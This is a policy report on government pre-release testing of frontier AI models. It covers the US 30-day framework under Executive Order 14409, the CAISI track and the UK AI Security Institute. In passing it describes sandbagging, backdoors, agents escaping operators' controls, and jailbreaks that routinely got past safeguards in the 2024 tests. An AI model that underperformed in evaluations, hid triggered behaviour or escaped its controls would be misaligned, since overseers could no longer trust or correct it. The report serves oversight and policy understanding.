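# Voluntary testing of AI models before release: the US 30-day framework, the UK approach and their limits

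## How governments came to test AI models before release

In a pre-deployment evaluation, the developer or someone outside the company tests an AI model's capabilities or safeguards before its release. Testers may check whether the model can guide a beginner through laboratory work with a dangerous pathogen, whether it can break into a computer network unaided, or how easily a user can get round the training and filters meant to make it refuse such requests. Governments care mostly about frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the current limit of what AI can do. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI.

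Since late 2023, the United Kingdom and the United States have each run a public institute to test AI models before release. The UK's is the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. Both depend on developers' agreement, since no law in either country requires a developer to hand over an unreleased model.

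### Test, audit and licence

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute's account of its first year of work, describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of what a system can do and where it is vulnerable. The institute thought the science too young for anyone to certify a system as safe on that basis. If a test reveals problems, the developer decides whether to add safeguards, postpone the release or go ahead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites British and American tests that found safety problems, which developers then fixed before release. Tests can therefore change what reaches the public, but only if the developer chooses to act on the results.

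An audit checks a company's claims and conduct against a stated standard. Brundage and colleagues define it using two narrower activities, verification and evaluation. Verification confirms whether a particular claim is true, such as how much computing power a company says it used in training. Evaluation measures the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. An auditor may do both, and examines the company's records, technology and statements with access to non-public information. Testing one model is narrower than an audit. Testers who find that a model's refusals are hard to break have not learned whether an outsider could steal the model from the company's servers, or whether employees already use a less restricted version in-house. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge the whole company's risk from one such part.

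*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, uses the term "approval regulation" for a regime in which a firm may not legally sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it on the evidence of experiments. A regulator could run the same tests that AISI runs today, but a model that failed would be kept off the market. The American precedents are the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft types and the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Drug approval grew out of a 1937 disaster, when a company sold a liquid strep medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. In 1938 Congress responded with a law that made firms submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, though it gave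 the agency only 60 days to refuse one. Amendments in 1962 raised that to 180 days and required clinical trials of effectiveness.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) considered requiring a licence to deploy AI models widely, if the models came to pose severe enough risks to public safety, and a further licence to develop them. The reason for licensing development was that thieves can steal a model before its release, and that companies use new models internally and try them on small groups well before launch. The United States has so far chosen not to require such licences. Its present scheme is based on Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under section 3(c), the order's testing provisions do not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance.

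### What testers can get access to

How much testers can find depends on what the developer provides. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it and the time allowed for testing.

The most limited access a tester can have is the public interface, the same chat window or API that customers use. If the model refuses a question about growing a pathogen, the tester learns that the safeguards worked on that occasion, but not whether the model could have answered. Usage limits may also keep the tester from repeating a question often enough for a statistically sound result. With only this access, testing cannot begin until the model has been released.

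A "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training that teaches it to refuse, removes much of the ambiguity. The developer can also switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and replies. Testers can then measure what the model is able to do, which is roughly what a user who defeated every safeguard would obtain. The AI Security Institute wanted this version alongside the one meant for release, so that it could judge both the underlying risk and whether the safeguards were sufficient.

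Many current models also write out their reasoning, usually called the chain of thought, before they answer. Testers who can read it have a better chance of telling whether a model cannot do a task, is refusing, or is performing poorly for some unexplained reason. They may also notice dangerous reasoning that does not appear in the final answer.

All of this still counts as black-box access, because the tester sees only the model's input and output text. Testers cannot try every possible prompt, so the result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do using prompts, tools and computing time. Grey-box access gives the tester partial access to the model's internals. The tester may see the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, which give a steadier estimate from fewer runs, or may fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples)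 to draw out abilities that prompting leaves hidden. White-box access lets the tester see and alter all the model's internal calculations. Charnock and colleagues expect it to give the most accurate results and a better chance of catching "sandbagging", where a model performs below its real ability in a test. As of January 2026, they had found no case of an outside evaluator trying it on a model whose developer keeps the parameters private, but they relied on public information, so an undisclosed trial is possible.

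Developers have reasons to limit testers' access. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and a list of successful attacks on its safeguards would help criminals if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by letting testers work through a controlled connection while the parameters stay on the developer's own servers, and by adopting practices from other industries, such as non-disclosure agreements and expiring accounts. This seems plausible for grey-box testing, but the case for white-box testing rests more on analogy than on trials.

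With internal documents, such as the developer's own test results, a description of the training data and the design of the safeguards, outsiders can compare findings, look for blind spots and aim their attacks at weak points. The amount developers disclose varies widely. OpenAI once gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones. By contrast, for work on their safeguards, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes architectural details, documented vulnerabilities and the scores their classifiers produced. Documents cannot replace access to the model, though. A tester who can only prompt the model will probably miss a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), even after reading everything about the training data.

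The AI Security Institute (AISI) outlined three tiers of testing that take different amounts of time. The first uses automated tests that take a few days, and the whole process, including the report, takes one to two weeks. The standard tier includes manual work and lasts one to two weeks. The elevated tier involves full expert attacks, and sometimes studies of human users, and can take several weeks. A worrying result in a quick tier is meant to trigger a slower one, which requires the developer to be willing to wait. Charnock and colleagues record that AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

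### From Bletchley to the first joint tests

Governments formally took on a role in testing AI models at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the second day, lists the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, and industry leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and others. Neither China nor any Chinese company is on that list. Those present agreed that the risks of new models need to be assessed before and after deployment, and governments recognised that they have an increasing role in ensuring that outside evaluations take place. A UK government press release described this as a move away from leaving judgements of safety solely to the companies, but the statement is looser than that suggests. Governments "plan" to invest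 and to share results, each within its own legal framework, and no company undertook to submit any particular model.

The summit's concrete result was AISI, which Britain launched as the AI Safety Institute. Its first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due out in 2024. The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute within NIST after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

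At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, leading developers that had not yet published a framework for measuring their models' risks would do so before the following summit, in France. The most demanding commitment, as reported in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, was that a company would not develop or deploy a system whose risks it could not sufficiently mitigate. On paper this comes close to what a licence does, but it was voluntary, and the companies were to set the thresholds of acceptable risk themselves.

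The American institute gained access to American models three months later. On 29 August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) notes that such memoranda are not legally binding. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier company.

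The two institutes soon tested a model together. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, from November 2024, covers biology, cyber skills, software and AI development, and safeguards. The testers asked the model questions, gave it tasks to carry out with software tools, had scientists probe it by hand, and tried to get past its safeguards with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Publicly available jailbreaks worked in most of the American attempts, and AISI found that it could routinely get round the safeguards. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the model's release on 22 October, which did not require a licence. NIST cautioned that other AI systems had the same weakness and that safeguard results cannot on their own determine a model's risk.

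A month later, NIST published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. OpenAI had released the model on 5 December. This time the published work covered three domains but not safeguards. Experts from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the American cyber tests.

In both rounds the two institutes' cyber results pointed in opposite directions:

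| Model tested | US institute: share of 40 public challenges solved | Best comparison model | AISI: share of "apprentice"-level tasks solved | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.5% | 35% | 36% | 29% |
| o1 | 45% | 35% | 36% | 46% |

Some of the differences in scores are noise. The gap between 32.5% and 35% on 40 challenges is a single challenge, and NIST warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so the testers had to adapt their software to these problems. A better-optimised version might have scored higher. The two sets of tasks also differed, and neither is a safe basis for ranking the models. NIST called the findings in both reports preliminary and said that more time and resources could have broadened them. AISI published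 nothing on biology in either round, so outsiders have only the American findings.

### New names, and the return of testing to Washington

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute on 14 February. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January, and in June his administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* noted that the centre was expected at the time to turn from safety to speeding up AI. But it continued testing, and by May 2026 the Commerce Department counted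 more than 40 completed assessments, including some of unreleased models.

That month Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI for testing before and after release, and the department said that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs. Axios called it a sharp change for a White House that had prioritized rapid innovation. A day earlier, reports had appeared that the administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release, and Tom's Hardware named Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as the catalyst.

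Mythos Preview alarmed officials because it was skilled at finding flaws in software. Anthropic had held back from a general release and first given the model to a small group of companies that run critical infrastructure, under a programme named Project Glasswing. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, those companies reportedly used it to find thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used programs, so that they could be fixed before becoming public. The firm also says that AI models had found flaws in browsers and operating systems that had gone unreported for decades, and for some flaws had produced working attacks far faster than people could. Google's threat researchers had just identified, for the first time, an attacker exploiting an unpublished vulnerability with a technique developed by AI.

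The account of what prompted the executive order comes from press and legal commentary, and the order itself names no model. Still, this capability gave an administration that had shown little interest in the older safety agenda a practical reason to act. A model that can find flaws for a bank's engineers can also find them for a thief, so a good deal depends on who gets the model first and how long they have to patch. Early access therefore gave defenders time to fix flaws, in addition to giving evaluators time to test the model. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.

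## How the US 30-day framework works

Section 3 of President Trump's Executive Order 14409 covers model testing in fewer than 400 words. It gave three departments 60 days to build a secret test of AI models' hacking ability and design a voluntary framework through which developers could show the government their strongest models early. The Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security share the lead. The Department of War acts through the NSA, and Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Commerce Department, which houses NIST and its testing centre, has only a consulting role. According to the Congressional Research Service, the work was due on 1 August 2026.

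The emphasis on hacking fits the rest of the order, which is mostly about defending computer systems. Under Section 2, agencies are to harden federal networks and set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Section 3's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could guide a beginner through growing a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order's definition.

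### The secret benchmark and the NSA's decision

Under section 3(a), the agencies must develop and maintain a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. The order does not specify the threshold or describe the tests. It also provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have to build a benchmark.

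The wording of the clause leaves some doubt about whether the NSA director determines the threshold, the status of a particular model, or both. Mingyan Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), takes it to be both. She objects that an agency that sets a standard and also judges who meets it has nobody outside to catch its errors. She proposes that research centres already under contract to the Defense Department assess the evaluation standards, while the agencies keep the final decision. She accepts that this would take extra time and resources.

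The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn how its model scored. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers cannot opt out of this part of the scheme. Christopher Koopman, who runs the technology policy group the Abundance Institute, objected that "being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all." A company can decline to hand over its model, but it cannot see or contest the benchmark used to label the model.

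Koopman is right about the wording, but the complaint matters less for a model that nobody outside the company has used. The NSA cannot test such a model unless the developer provides access, which developers can do under section 3(b)(i) by asking the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. The NSA could test a model already on sale as any customer might. In either case, the label marks models that the government would like to see early but creates no duty under the order.

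### Thirty days at most, before trusted partners

The framework's usual name comes from Section 3(b)(ii), as do two common mistakes about it. Under the Federal Register text, a developer could let the government use a covered frontier model for "up to 30 days" before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners".

Thirty days is therefore the maximum, and a developer that offered the government five days would still comply with the order. The Congressional Research Service's description, "a window of 30 days", suggests a fixed length, but the order sets no minimum. It also does not require the developer to wait for the testers' findings, and it contains no procedure for extending the window if they find something alarming on the last day.

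The second mistake is to assume that the window ends at the public launch. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, for example, says companies give access up to 30 days before "releasing them", which most readers would take to mean the public launch. The order counts back from an earlier event, the release to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. (The word "other" implies that the government is itself the first trusted partner.) The public launch comes after that, and the order doesn't specify how long after. Anthropic had already started with a limited release for Claude Mythos Preview.

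The framework must include appropriate protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and against cyber attack and misuse by insiders. A leaked model could erase a developer's lead over competitors, and it could also put others at risk because the models covered are, by definition, good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. It also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about their models' design and training data.

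Under section 3(b)(iii), the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The purpose is to give defenders a head start, and section 2 lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that agencies should help to get such tools. But the order has no eligibility criteria and no procedure for resolving disagreements over whom to include. Early access to a model of this kind is valuable commercially as well as defensively, so a company left off the list has reason to ask why. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria based on an organisation's function, so that a water company, for example, could tell whether it qualifies.

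Under section 3(c), none of this authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. That limits only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. Export controls are one such power, and in June 2026 the administration blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he was satisfied with the safeguards, as Zimmermann (2026) reported in *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*. An executive order also cannot stop Congress from making testing compulsory.

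### How 90 days became 30

Trump signed the order on 2 June, on his second attempt. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the White House shared a draft with companies late on Tuesday 19 May, two days before the planned signing. Trump called off the signing that Thursday, when some executives were already travelling to Washington. "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

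Press accounts disagree about whether the draft's 90-day review period was a minimum or a maximum. SiliconANGLE described a review "at least 90 days" before release, while The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last minute calls* has "up to 90 days". The lobbying firm BGR compared the draft with the signed version, and its *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) supports the maximum. BGR's account deserves more weight because it is detailed enough to include a change in which Commerce Department official the agencies had to consult. The draft was also voluntary and already had a clause disclaiming any mandatory licence.

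Before the signing collapsed, technology companies pushed to shorten the window to 14 days, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*, which cites The Information and other outlets. BGR attributes the proposal to "some industry officials", and neither outlet names the companies.

Accounts differ on who persuaded Trump not to sign the order. The Decoder, drawing on the Washington Post and Politico, reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March, called him between the Wednesday evening and the Thursday morning to warn that the review could slow AI development. Musk replied that he had spoken to Trump only after the president had declined to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Nobody reported a similar denial from Sacks. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive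 order* (2026) gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation" and that Sacks hated the order too. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* adds that the opponents found allies on the National Economic Council and among the vice president's staff.

The industry was split, and AI developers in general did not demand the shorter window. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the longest history of government testing, had indicated support for the voluntary system. The evidence indicates only that some companies asked for 14 days, Sacks opposed the draft, and the version that Trump signed twelve days later allowed 30. None of these accounts identifies who proposed the 30-day window.

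Very little else changed. The government would still set the standard for a covered model and help choose who got early access to it. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the result a minor win for the industry. He thought Sacks had won the delay but "lost the war", since Trump then signed practically the same document. Cooksey also noted that companies still feared the voluntary system might become mandatory.

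BGR found one other notable difference, in the Commerce Department's role. The May draft had the agencies consult the director of NIST, while the signed order has them consult the Secretary of Commerce through that director. The change came while the spy agencies and the Commerce Department were at odds over who should do the testing, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The signed order gave Secretary Lutnick a formal part in the consultation but left the decision on covered models with the NSA.

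### What is known of the August framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it did not release the document, disclose the measures testers would use or say when companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). It has not published the text since. Almost everything known about the contents comes from people who were briefed at White House meetings with industry and spoke to reporters anonymously. Their account, in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, is plausible and specific, but outsiders cannot check it against the document.

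According to those sources, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks". If this is accurate, the August definition differs from the June order in at least two ways. It excludes open models, which the order did not mention, and its "national security risks" could extend well beyond hacking to threats such as biological weapons. The sources did not explain how this definition relates to the NSA's classified threshold. A developer with a strong but not leading model would struggle to tell in advance whether the framework applied to it, though the sources thought many companies with less advanced systems would be left out.

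The exclusion of open models reportedly comes with a statement that nothing in the framework should restrict them once developers have released them. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross called open source a "vital" part of American AI and wanted other countries to prefer American open-source models, on the same day the White House told major developers about the exclusion. The exclusion thus matched the administration's trade policy, though critics dispute whether excluding open models is good for security.

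Axios's sources also described how the government would handle the models during the review. Employees would have limited access, the models would be kept in high-security environments, and detailed logs would record who used them. Axios does not specify whose employees it means, but government staff seem most likely, since the order asks for protection against insiders. Several officials from different parts of the administration would carry out the review, instead of a single office. This is compatible with the NSA director deciding which models count as covered, but it leaves open who would compile the findings and report them to the developer.

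Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they intend to release. This makes technical sense because developers continue to train and adjust a model until late in the process, and results from an early version may not hold for the final one. For example, the version of OpenAI's o1 that the American and British institutes received in 2024 had faults that may have lowered its scores. But a nearly finished model has a launch date, a marketing plan and customers waiting, which makes it more expensive for the company to agree to changes.

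Axios's sources were unsure who would count as a trusted partner, and whether a foreign government could be one. In September, reports appeared that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was over, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

It is unclear whether the framework was in regular use by the end of the summer. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models" but did not name any participating company (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". CBS News points out that neither side has to disclose a review, so although Altman's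 remark is evidence of at least one submission, the total is unknown.

Kosiba's ambition also reflects the NSA's position as a prospective user of the models it judges. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, that directs the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. ExecutiveGov presented Kosiba's remarks mainly as a plan to acquire top AI technology faster. Using the models could improve the NSA's testing, since its staff know how to use such tools for attack and defence, but it also means that a request for early access may not be only about safety.

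### The older track at the Commerce Department

The government could already test models through CAISI at NIST before the order, and it still can. CAISI had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic by 5 May 2026, almost a month before Trump signed the order.

The agreements cover more than section 3 does. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* mentions evaluation before public release, assessment after it and other joint research, with no 30-day limit. Tom's Hardware reports that the centre examines biological and chemical weapons risks as well as cyber security. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. The order does not mention this kind of access, and reporting on the August framework does not make clear whether the government would get it under that framework.

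The centre's 40-odd evaluations up to May show a working relationship with developers, but NIST gave no breakdown that would let outsiders judge how deep the evaluations were. Other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security that CAISI convenes. Evaluators from across government may join the tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which matters because some of the most useful knowledge for a test is itself secret, such as how real attackers break into a power network or which steps in making a weapon are hardest. People who hold that knowledge can help CAISI's staff, and they gain access to models through an office that companies already deal with. Lutnick had designated the centre industry's "primary point of contact" within the government for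 testing commercial AI systems.

That mandate depends on the department's continued support. Tom's Hardware noted in May that the centre had no permanent legal standing and that bills to give it one had not passed. Its leadership has also been unstable. The administration removed Collin Burns as director within days of his starting in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, the head of NIST was still acting as director, and the centre's $10 million annual budget was about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

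By October 2026 the centre had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed an executive order directing agencies to use "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The NSA now has a Super Intelligence Security Center, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

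### How the two tracks fit together

The tracks overlap, but no public document explains how they divide the work. The order gives the Commerce Department, through NIST, a say in designing the benchmark and the framework. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, from 12 October, says CAISSI "plays a role" in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, but doesn't describe the role. The agencies can work together, as they did in October when CAISSI, the NSA and CISA jointly published ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that escape their operators' controls during training or testing.

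A developer cannot tell from public sources whether one submission serves both tracks, or whether testing by CAISSI uses up part of the 30 days. It is also unclear whether CAISSI's staff run the classified benchmark or see its results, and which agency's view would prevail if the NSA thought a model dangerous and CAISSI did not. The order does not prevent a company from giving CAISSI a model months before the NSA's window opens. The five companies with agreements may have private answers to some of these questions that a newcomer would lack.

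Since October the administration has moved control of testing closer to the White House. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal AI policy (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). A week later CNA relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. According to the same report, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage the centre six months earlier, before the order was issued. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

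These moves may bring the tracks together in practice, since the order also gives Cairncross and Kratsios consulting roles. Critics fear that political advisers could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. The framework remains voluntary. On 17 November MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* still described the order as a voluntary approach, which a new bill in Congress would replace with compulsory review. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials met companies that had signed a separate White House accord in September and agreed dates for them to hire outside auditors and strengthen internal controls. The reported milestones concern the companies' own supervision and do not change the 30-day framework.

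### One model from first contact to launch

To see how the steps follow one another, suppose a developer with a CAISSI agreement is training a closed model called Alder in early 2027 and chooses to use the framework. All dates below are invented, and only the sequence and the 30-day ceiling come from the order.

| Date in 2027 | What the developer does | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
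| 1 February | Tells the NSA that Alder is good at finding software flaws and asks whether it is a covered frontier model | Ask for access to run the benchmark, but not insist on it |
| 22 February | Learns that the NSA director has designated Alder | Decide on the designation and how much of the assessment to share |
| 1 March | Provides a near-final version, which opens the window | Test the model for up to 30 days; CAISSI can also test it under its own agreement |
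| 18 March | Hears that testers got Alder to write a working attack on software that controls water pumps | Advise stronger safeguards, a delay or a warning to the software's maker, but order none of them |
| 24 March | Proposes twelve trusted partners | Suggest others, such as rural water utilities, and object to names |
| 31 March | Releases Alder to the partners | Ask for more time, which the developer may refuse; help to distribute patches |
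| 12 May | Releases Alder to the public | Nothing under section 3; CAISSI can continue testing under its agreement |

The government's window opens 72 days before the public launch because the 30 days run up to the trusted partners' release, which comes six weeks before the public one. If the 30 days ran up to the public launch, the window would open on 12 April, when the partners had already had Alder for almost two weeks. The developer chooses the length of the gap between the two releases. If the maker of the pump software needed eight weeks to fix the flaw and get the patch to every utility, officials could ask for a later launch, but section 3 would give them no way to impose it.

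In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for a government access period. For Alder's developer, how much this period delays the release depends on what else has to happen in March. If its own staff are still testing the safeguards, the government can work alongside them and may not delay the release. If the model is otherwise ready, a full access period means a month without revenue from it, while a competitor that stays out of the framework can launch at once.

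The result on 18 March would be the hardest for the arrangement to handle. The developer might spend the remaining twelve days training Alder to refuse such requests, but the testers' measurements of its safeguards would then describe an older version. The order does not require a second test, so a company in a hurry could check the changes itself and keep to its schedule, though a cautious one would offer a second test and postpone the partners' release.

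The developer could also shorten the timeline. It could open the window on 26 March and give the government five days. It could skip the partner stage and launch publicly on 31 March, a case the order does not address. If it planned to publish Alder's weights for anyone to download, the framework that Axios's sources described would not cover the model.

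## How the UK scheme works and how it differs from the American one

Britain has no counterpart to Executive Order 14409. Developers show AISI their models before release by agreement, and a developer that stopped doing so would break no law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the institute relies on the companies' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came to much the same view in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026). They wrote that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models nor the disclosure of incidents.

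Companies' goodwill has so far given the UK wide access to frontier models. In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Reuters that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies that give AISI their models early. Narayan was defending the arrangement, so he had reason to describe it generously. His claim also leaves out China, where the committee notes that developers increasingly publish open-weight models. AISI can download and test those like anyone else, but by then nobody can reverse the release.

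### A team inside government

Until the summer of 2026, AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). That July, DSIT (2026) published a list of its agencies and other public bodies. AISI was not on it, which suggests that the institute was a team within the department. Bodies on the list, such as the research funder UK Research and Innovation, have their own boards and an official who accounts to Parliament for their money. Acts of Parliament created some of them and often set out how independent they should be.

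A team inside a department has none of these protections. Its staff answer to a minister through senior civil servants, and the government can rename it, move it or change its task without asking Parliament. The government renamed AISI in 2025 and moved it to a different department in 2026.

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026 and dissolved DSIT, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reported that AISI went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, while AI regulation went to an enlarged business department. The people who test models therefore work in a different department from the officials who would presumably draft any law on testing. Narayan, the AI minister, links the two departments, and both published his main speech on AI safety that October.

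Verdict reports critics' fears that the break-up would weaken the government's focus on AI safety. However, the institute is now closer to the prime minister, and its views do reach him. On 30 November, Burnham quoted a letter to a parliamentary committee in which AISI wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The letter and Burnham's public use of it show that the institute has not been silenced. But the letter also suited Burnham, who had made control of AI the main goal of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. A finding that embarrassed him would be a better test of the institute's independence.

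AISI's leaders have also worked on policy well beyond testing. Jade Leung was the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser until the end of September 2026, when she stepped back from both full-time posts for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) also names her as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. In the same notice, Narayan credits her with building the institute and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas the government sets aside for data centres. This mix of duties is ordinary for a government adviser and gives technical staff a voice in policy, but it would be odd for a regulator, who would have to keep some distance from efforts to win investment from the industry.

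In its annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) says AISI had grown to more than 100 technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri praise the institute for drawing such people into government for less than the private sector pays. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts CAISI's $10 million budget at about an eighth of AISI's, which implies that AISI's is about $80 million a year.

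The ratio compares AISI with only one of the American testers, CAISI. The 30-day framework draws mainly on the NSA and other security agencies, whose staff and computers are not in CAISI's budget. Britain spends far more than the US on its civilian institute, but the ratio is little help in judging which government could test a model's hacking ability more thoroughly.

### One evaluation from access to report

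Suppose the developer of Alder, the invented closed model from the earlier example, also has an agreement with AISI. It gives the model to the US government and to AISI in London on 1 March 2027, then launches it publicly on 12 May. AISI's methods in this example come from its own descriptions and published tests, but the findings about Alder are made up.

The developer first decides what to supply. AISI would like the version meant for the public, a helpful-only version and documents on the safeguards, but it cannot require the developer to provide them. If the testers had only the public version, they would have to guess how much the model would help an attacker who got round the safeguards.

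AISI regularly tests models on cyber, chemistry and biology, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Its joint tests with the American institute in 2024 also covered software and AI development, as well as safeguards. For chemistry and biology, testers might ask Alder the questions a beginner would have when stuck halfway through a laboratory procedure. For cyber, they might set hacking tasks graded by the skill a person would need. To measure autonomy, they could give the model a long software project and record how far it gets without help, since a model that can work for hours without supervision can also do harm in that time. They would then return to the public version and try to get past its safeguards with jailbreaks.

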